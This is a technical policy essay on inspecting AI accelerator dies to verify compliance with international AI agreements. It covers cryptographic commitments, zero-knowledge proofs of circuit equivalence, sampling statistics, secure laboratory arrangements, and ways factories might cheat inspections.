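Inspectors could also judge a die by its total number of flags, without examining individual cells. If a factory had substituted a completely different accelerator, most of the cells would fail to match, and the software would raise hundreds of millions of flags. The parties could agree to reject any die with more than a million. Even at the highest false-flag rate in the experiment, a genuine chip would stay well below that limit.

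Under that rule, a factory could change several hundred thousand cells without failing inspection. This is less than 0.1% of the chip, so there would be little room for extra calculating units. But a small change could matter much more if it switched off a built-in limit on the chip's performance. Inspectors could apply a stricter test to the circuits that enforce such a limit and use the total for everything else.

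### Sealing a design with a commitment

A reduced file is useful only if it describes an already approved design. Otherwise a factory could supply the reduced file of a forbidden chip, and that chip's dies would match the file. The designer therefore needs a way to commit to the design when it is approved, without giving inspectors a copy.

A commitment works like a sealed envelope that the designer hands over now and may open later. The recipient can't see inside until the designer opens it, and the designer can't change the contents.

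A common way to make a commitment is to use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one shape in the layout file would produce a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. The designer adds a long random number to the layout file, calculates the hash and gives only the hash to the inspectors. To open the commitment later, the designer reveals the file and the random number, and the inspectors repeat the calculation. Without the random number, someone who had obtained a possible version of the file could test whether it was the right one.

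Designers could also commit separately to each square of the layout and later open only the squares that inspectors choose. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026) point out in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* that separate commitments let an owner release a design gradually, although they are discussing sales rather than inspections.

A different kind of commitment makes it possible to calculate with the sealed values. The designer has a secret number *u*, and the inspector has a secret key Δ. A preliminary procedure gives the inspector a random number *v* and gives the designer a number *q*, such that:

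*q* = *v* + *u* × Δ

Suppose the designer's secret is 7, the inspector's key is 5 and the random number is 12. The designer receives 12 + 7 × 5 = 47. The inspector knows 12 and 5, but these reveal nothing about the 7. If the designer later claims that its secret was 8, it has to produce 12 + 8 × 5 = 52. It does not know the key, so it cannot tell how much to add to 47. Real systems use numbers too large to guess in practice.

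The parties can add committed values without revealing them, and they can check a multiplication with a short exchange of messages. These two operations are enough to check a long proof about a circuit that the inspector never sees. However, each commitment convinces only the inspector who holds the key, which is a drawback for an international agreement. A designer could publish a single hash for every government to see, but would have to repeat the commitment procedure with each inspector who wanted to check the proof.

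### Proving what a secret circuit does

Shen, Huang and Jin used these commitments to build ZK-CEC, a system for companies that license circuit blocks to other chip designers. A buyer wants to know that a block works before paying for it, but a seller who shows it first may lose the sale. With ZK-CEC, the seller can prove that its secret circuit does the same thing as a public specification. The specification can be a simple but inefficient circuit, since the seller's secret is how to do the same job with fewer gates.

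Earlier systems tested hidden circuits by simulation. The buyer chose some inputs, and the seller proved that the outputs were correct. Shen and colleagues object that such tests can miss a malicious circuit that reacts only to a rare input. Their system covers every possible input:

1. The seller connects the secret circuit and the public one to the same inputs and adds gates that output 1 if their results ever differ. The circuits are equivalent if no input can produce that 1.
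2. It translates the combined circuit into a list of simple logical statements called clauses. For example, an AND gate with inputs *a* and *b* and output *c* becomes three clauses: "*a* or not *c*", "*b* or not *c*" and "not *a* or not *b* or *c*".
3. It adds the claim that the results differ and runs an ordinary solver program to show that this leads to a contradiction. Each step combines two clauses into a new one. From "*x* or *y*" and "not *x* or *z*", for instance, it follows that "*y* or *z*".
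4. It commits to the clauses and to every step of this argument.
5. The two sides check each step on the sealed values. The buyer learns that the steps are valid and end in a contradiction, but not what they contain.

A dishonest seller could hide a contradiction in the secret circuit's clauses, such as "*x*" together with "not *x*", so that the argument would reach a contradiction whatever the circuit did. ZK-CEC prevents this by making the seller prove that the secret clauses are consistent. The seller must also prove that these clauses share nothing with the public clauses except the circuit's inputs and outputs, and must open the public clauses so that the buyer can check them.

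The buyer does learn a few things, including the length of the argument and the approximate number of gates in the circuit. The seller may be happy to reveal the gate count, because a small circuit is a selling point. The parties to an AI agreement might even want this number, if the agreement limited the size of certain circuits.

Shen and colleagues tested a few dozen small circuits, with 80 gigabytes of memory for each side. They also tried a faster version that merges some of the steps:

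| Circuit | Clauses in the secret circuit | Steps in the argument | Time | Time with merged steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit adder | 128 | 1,671 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 8-bit floating-point multiplier | 354 | 10,828 | 27 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 4-bit multiplier | 246 | 16,250 | 53 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5-bit multiplier | 436 | 100,619 | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 6-bit multiplier | 683 | 667,234 | 69 minutes | 24 minutes |
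| Part of the AES encryption standard | 700 | 236,862 | 83 minutes | 29 minutes |

The researchers report that merging makes the proof up to 2.88 times as fast but reveals how many steps are in each merged group. They argue that the buyer still couldn't reconstruct the circuit, because even a 4-bit adder's argument could have more than 10^136 possible structures. That count doesn't show that the structures are equally likely, however, and a buyer who knew how engineers usually design adders might be able to rule out most of them.

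Proof time grew quickly with the size of the multiplier. Going from four bits to five multiplied it by eight, and adding a sixth bit multiplied it by almost ten. If each further bit multiplied the time by ten, an 8-bit multiplier would take nearly five days without merging. In practice, proofs for larger circuits ran out of memory or time. For the 4-bit and 5-bit multipliers, even the faster version took about 2,500 times as long as an ordinary solver with access to the circuit.

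ZK-CEC also handles only combinational circuits, which don't store data. Shen and colleagues suggest dividing a larger design into modules and checking the logic between one set of registers and the next. This might suit AI chips, since a designer could prove one multiplier correct and then show that the rest of the array consists of copies of it.

But inspectors enforcing an agreement on AI chips would mainly need to know how powerful a chip is, not whether its multipliers give the right answers. To prove that a whole accelerator matched a public specification, the designer would have to publish what the accelerator does, including much of the architecture the designer wants to protect. ZK-CEC would be more useful for a small circuit whose purpose is public, such as one that limits the chip's speed.

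### Letting the inspector choose the question

In ZK-CEC, the designer knows exactly what it is proving. Inspectors may prefer to keep their question secret so that a factory can't prepare for it. *BlindMarket* (Liu, Judson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides the design from the buyer and the question from the seller.

The seller translates each design in its catalogue into clauses and scrambles them with random bits. The buyer picks one through oblivious transfer, a cryptographic procedure that hides the choice from the seller. The buyer then writes a question about the design's behaviour, such as whether two users can ever access the same component at once. Finally, the two sides run a joint encrypted calculation that unscrambles the design and answers the question without showing either side the other's secret.

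Liu and colleagues report that the system verified 12 of 13 designs. A small control circuit took about a minute, while a debugging interface took four days. A memory controller would have taken 37 days, but the time fell to about five minutes when the seller first removed every part of the design irrelevant to the question. To do this, the seller has to know which signal the question is about, but the buyer can hide its real interest by also asking about decoy designs.

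BlindMarket is unsuitable for inspections in its present form for two reasons. First, its privacy guarantees assume that both sides follow the procedure, and a party could make the answer wrong by entering false data, as a factory with something to hide might. Second, an AI chip goes through more than a billion clock cycles every second, but the tests covered only one to seven cycles of each circuit's operation, so they would miss a forbidden function that started on the eighth.

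### From the file to the silicon

Both cryptographic systems prove facts about a digital file. A factory could commit to a harmless design, prove everything inspectors asked about it, and then manufacture a different chip. Better cryptography alone cannot solve this problem, because someone still has to examine the physical chip.

Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, lists "proof of fabrication", showing that a chip matches its design, as an open challenge. He writes for blockchain developers who want secure chips they can use without trusting the manufacturer. He suggests photographing the chip under a microscope and comparing the photographs with an open-source design, which would let anyone repeat the check. But companies with valuable AI accelerators are unlikely to publish their layouts.

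The easiest way to check a die against a hidden layout would be to use a computer that both sides trusted. The factory would load the layout file, and the computer would check it against the commitment made at approval. It would then compare the file with the microscope's pictures, report whether they matched and erase everything. This needs no zero-knowledge proof, and hashing the file takes very little time compared with the imaging. The commitment stops the factory from loading the wrong file, but both sides still have to trust the microscope and the computer, as with any information barrier.

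With a zero-knowledge proof, inspectors would not need to trust the computer. The microscope would commit to each picture when taking it, and the factory would keep the pictures. The factory would then prove that the agreed software reported a match when run on those pictures and the committed layout. Inspectors would still have to check that the microscope was photographing the right die and that nobody had fed it old pictures.

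No published experiment appears to have tried this, and it would be very slow with current methods. The ordinary comparison took about four hours for the 28-nanometre chip. If the proof slowed it down by a factor of 2,500, as with the small multipliers in ZK-CEC, checking less than one square millimetre would take 10,000 hours, which is more than a year. Image comparison is a different kind of calculation, so the real factor could be much higher or lower. Researchers might also find a way to do most of the image processing outside the proof.

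X-rays might eventually replace some of the destructive work. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, an online forum discussion, quotes Puschner and colleagues as saying that X-ray scans could show all the metal layers in three dimensions without destroying the chip, but that this research is at an early stage. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* reports that the sharpest scans still need a particle accelerator. If the die survived, a second laboratory could scan it after a dispute. But the scans would also show the wiring that pictures from the back leave out, so they would need even stronger protection.

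Until such proofs become practical, inspectors could settle for seeing a small part of the design. The designer would commit to the layout square by square, and the inspectors would choose a few squares at random after the factory had made the chip. The designer would open only those squares, and the laboratory would photograph only the matching places on the die. The inspectors would still see those places in full detail, however, and squares from many inspections could add up to most of the design. The parties would therefore need to limit how many squares of each design inspectors may ever open.

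## Proposals for AI agreements, and one arrangement worked through

Several proposals for AI agreements would have inspectors check finished chips, but none appears to specify who would open a chip, who would see the images or what would happen to them afterwards. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says inspectors could check whether factories make chips in line with any agreement on hardware. Scher and Thiergart propose checks for agreements that would rely on mechanisms inside the chip, such as a circuit that stops it from working without a licence. A designer could build a back door into such a circuit, so inspectors would examine the design, perhaps many times during development, and then test a few randomly chosen chips. To prevent leaks, each country would send a small group of experts with strong information security. Scher and Thiergart don't say how many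 chips the experts would need or which laboratory would open them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, go furthest. Inspectors would delayer and scan a random sample of chips, then check that each die matches the declared layout and that the layout matches the declared netlist. If they didn't trust the designer either, they would also have to check the declared design for back doors. To save time, a laboratory could delayer many copies of a chip at once, stopping at a different layer on each, although this would cost more and destroy more chips.

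Baker, Kulp and colleagues discuss secrecy only briefly. They write that such checks may require significant disclosures of intellectual property, though perhaps less significant than they first appear, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips. That reason does not apply to new chips whose designs have not been stolen. The researchers also list matching a scanned layout to the designer's source code as an open research problem.

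In his earlier study of nuclear arms control, Baker sketches a system in which inspectors check chips soon after production. He expects inspections of the machines that make the chips to raise stronger secrecy concerns. He stresses that the sketch is not a policy suggestion, and his optimism about secrecy depends on someone first developing private, secure and affordable ways to inspect hardware.

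In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements. They assume that a state will cheat whenever it expects not to be caught. They suggest checking at chip factories that hardware matches the expected designs, but their main solutions concern computations in data centres, not dies.

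The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explicitly accepts the risk that verification will leak sensitive information. Its chip controls mostly concern where chips go and how their owners use them. For example, it would ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors outside monitored facilities. Notes to a related treaty draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommend monitoring the factories that make logic dies and high-bandwidth memory. According to the notes, AI chips are easy to recognise by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. The notes don't cover destructive sampling or the secrecy of designs.

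*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Six include tracking chip production, but only three include inspecting chip factories. The paper analyses only technical feasibility and explicitly excludes "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions", a category that covers the chip companies' objection to inspections.

Even the technical feasibility of inspection is unsettled. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates physical inspection in general as possible today. But it also cites a framework for auditing AI companies from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), in which destructive testing of hardware samples belongs to the highest of four levels of assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the top two levels as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". At the highest level, auditors could rule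 out serious deception by the company, which is also what treaty inspectors would want.

### One die, step by step

The arrangement below is an illustration, not a published proposal. It combines practices from chemical and nuclear inspections, patent cases and chip laboratories. In it, a foundry in one country makes an AI accelerator for a designer in another, and both countries have joined an agreement with an international inspectorate.

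1. Before production, reviewers read the layout file at the designer's offices, under restrictions like those in a court's protective order, and decide whether the agreement permits the design. The designer gives the inspectorate a commitment to the whole file and separate commitments to each small square of it.
2. The foundry reports each finished batch and the design it contains, then holds the batch. Inspectors pick eight dies at random and choose one to open. Both sides seal the other seven as a reserve.
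3. Both sides take the chosen die to a laboratory in the foundry's country that they control jointly. The foundry's technicians prepare the die and operate the microscope, since they already know the process and have the layout file. Inspectors watch the work and choose where the microscope looks.
4. The images go straight to a computer with no network connection. It checks the layout file against the commitment, compares the file with the images, and displays "yes", "no" or "inconclusive". Both sides have already tested it on one die that matches its file and one that does not.
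5. Only the answer leaves the laboratory. After a yes, both sides destroy the computer's storage together. After any other answer, they encrypt the images so that nobody can open them without two keys. The inspectorate holds one key and the foundry's government holds the other.
6. Disputes go to three engineers whom the agreement names in advance. They can order both sides to use their keys, but may view the images only in the laboratory. The designer receives notice and can object.

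If the foundry's government refused to use its key, the result would count as a no, so that the government couldn't hide a bad result by refusing. A foundry that wanted evidence for its own defence, as TSMC did after the Huawei teardown, could ask to keep the images under two keys even after a yes.

How much this information barrier protects the designer and the foundry depends on what inspectors ask.

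### Is this the declared product?

For this question, the computer needs pictures of the standard cells in a few small squares, taken from the back of the die. It also needs the outlines and anonymous labels of the cells in those squares, but no metal wiring and no cross-section. If a fraction *f* of the die differs from the declared design, the chance that *k* random squares all miss the difference is about:

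(1 − *f*)^*k*

Suppose the factory has filled a fifth of the die with undeclared circuits. The chance that twenty squares would all miss them is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If each square is 0.1 millimetres wide, the microscope has to cover only 0.2 square millimetres, which takes about seven hours at 5 nanometres and three microseconds per pixel. If the factory had instead altered only 1% of the die, twenty squares would miss the change 82% of the time, and inspectors would need about 300 squares for a 95% chance of finding it.

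The foundry's technicians see the images, which contain nothing the foundry doesn't already know. Inspectors see the positions of the squares and the answer. If the answer is yes, they learn only that the declaration was true for the places they checked, so the main danger is that the equipment secretly keeps a copy of the images.

The parties also need to agree on how many mismatched cells to tolerate. At the density of the 28-nanometre chip that Puschner and colleagues tested, twenty squares would contain about 300,000 cells. At the highest rate of false flags in that test, an unaltered die would produce about 90 mismatches. A limit of 300 would pass that die and fail one with a fifth of its area replaced, which would produce tens of thousands.

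If the computer returns a "no", the laboratory opens a reserve die and photographs the same squares to rule out dust. If the result is "no" again, the case goes to the panel, and the designer opens its commitments for only the disputed squares. The panel might find a small repair that the designer had forgotten to register, or a forbidden circuit.

A factory could also cheat by keeping its forbidden chips out of the declared batches, and no test of a declared die would reveal this. Harack and colleagues make the general point that it is much easier to show that something exists than that nothing else does. Inspectors would need production records, informants and intelligence to find undeclared batches.

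### Does it exceed the capability limit?

A photograph doesn't show how fast a chip runs. Its peak speed, in operations per second, is roughly:

arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock cycles per second

A chip with 100,000 units that each perform two operations per cycle could reach 300 trillion operations per second at 1.5 billion cycles per second, which would be legal under a limit of 500 trillion. The same die would reach the limit at 2.5 billion cycles per second, but its images would look the same. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest scanning a chip to work out its operations per cycle and measuring its clock speed separately, for example from its electromagnetic emissions.

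The least intrusive way to count the units is to count them once, in the layout file, when the reviewers approve the design. If a sampled die then matches that design, inspectors need no further images and only have to run a working chip from the same batch to find its highest clock speed. Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing a new chip with known devices, which would reveal less but give only an approximate answer.

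At the laboratory, inspectors learn only whether the chip is within the limit, but the reviewers learn much more because they have studied the architecture. For this check, the reviewers' duty of secrecy and the ban on their designing chips afterwards protect the designer more than any precaution with the microscope.

A factory might cheat by shipping chips with a low clock speed and raising it later with a software update. Inspectors should therefore assume the highest speed the silicon can sustain, unless the designer has locked the clock permanently. A package can also hold several dies that are each within the limit but exceed it together, so the limit should apply to the whole package. Inspectors can count the dies and memory stacks before the laboratory destroys anything.

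Spare units could cause false alarms. Manufacturers often switch off faulty parts of a die and sell the rest. A die with 170,000 of the units described above could reach 510 trillion operations per second, but only 450 trillion if the manufacturer had disabled 20,000 of them. The designer would have to show the panel that nobody could switch the disabled units back on.

### Is the required security circuit present?

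An agreement might require each chip to contain a security module, a circuit that could, for example, check that the chip's firmware is genuine. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only this module, which would save time and leave the rest of the die unphotographed. They also want developers to create and publish designs for such modules. If the parties used a published design, inspectors could look at the module's images themselves, because its circuit would not be secret. The images would still reveal the foundry's wire spacing.

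The main difficulty, which Baker and colleagues warn about, is that a factory could include a decoy that copies the module perfectly but controls nothing. To rule this out, the laboratory has to follow the module's wires into the rest of the chip, where they become part of the designer's secret circuit. The computer could trace the wires and report only whether they reach the parts named in the approved design.

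This check requires imaging every wiring layer. If the module and its surroundings covered one square millimetre and the chip had 15 layers, one microscope would need about 500 hours. With 15 dies and 15 microscopes, each working on a different layer, imaging would take about 33 hours. The inspectors would have to take more than eight dies for this check.

Ansari describes a different design, in which thousands of tiny security blocks across the die each control a piece of essential logic. Having so many blocks makes the protection harder to bypass. But to confirm that the blocks were connected, the laboratory would have to photograph parts of the designer's logic all over the die, so using more blocks for security would expose more of the design.

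A genuine module could also run malicious firmware. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may have to scan the memory that stores firmware, ideally only the part that holds the first program to run when the chip starts. The dies they scan should not yet hold any keys.

If the computer can't trace a connection, the cause may be a damaged layer or a software error, so the laboratory would follow the same wire on a reserve die. The panel could then try to start a working chip with unapproved firmware. If the chip started, it would fail the inspection even if its images looked good.

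### Why the questions must be fixed beforehand

Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of remaining possibilities. Forty answers can therefore distinguish between:

2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776

possibilities, or about 10^12. An inspector who could choose each question freely could single out one design from a list of a trillion candidates without ever seeing an image.

The capability limit shows how this could happen if inspectors could keep changing it. They might first ask whether the chip has more than 65,536 arithmetic units, then raise or lower the limit depending on the answer. For any chip with up to 131,072 units, they would know the exact number after 17 questions. Allowing "inconclusive" as a third answer could make the leak faster, since 26 three-way answers are enough to distinguish 10^12 possibilities.

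Fixed questions reveal much less because inspectors can usually predict the answer. If they are already 99% sure that a die matches its declaration, a yes-or-no answer gives them only about 0.08 bits of information on average. Forty such answers would give about three bits, compared with 40 bits for perfectly chosen questions. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest limiting the results of checks on AI computations to a few bits.

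The agreement should therefore fix the wording of each question, the thresholds and the maximum number of answers before inspectors take any dies. That maximum should apply to each design, not to each visit, because the inspectorate could combine answers from many visits. Inspectors can still choose the squares at random, since an honest factory's die should match wherever they look.

### Whose laboratory

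Each possible laboratory requires somebody to trust an outsider:

| Who runs the laboratory | Whom the inspectors must trust | Whom the chip's designer and foundry must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The host country | Staff and equipment under the control of the state they are checking | The host government, which is foreign to the designer |
| The inspectorate | Its own staff | Staff from every member state, including rivals |
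| A third state | A government that may favour one side | The same government, and whoever carries the die abroad |
| A commercial firm | A company that may want business from chipmakers | A company that may sell chip analyses to their competitors |

If the laboratory is in the host country, the die never crosses a border, which avoids some export-control problems. Joint control makes it harder for the host to fake a result. Scher and Thiergart propose similar safeguards for a data centre that rival states could both trust: staff who live on site with little outside contact, and limits on how much information can leave. They estimate that developing such a data centre would take one to six years.

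A third state's laboratory could still examine a reserve die after a dispute, if the designer and the host government agreed to send the die abroad. Commercial firms have the most public experience with recent chips, so they could train the joint laboratory's staff without handling any samples.

The world would need few joint laboratories at first. The treaty notes on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies estimate that probably only two or three plants can run the five-nanometre process behind most AI chips. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. But China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and each new country that makes advanced chips would need either its own laboratory or an agreement to send its dies elsewhere.
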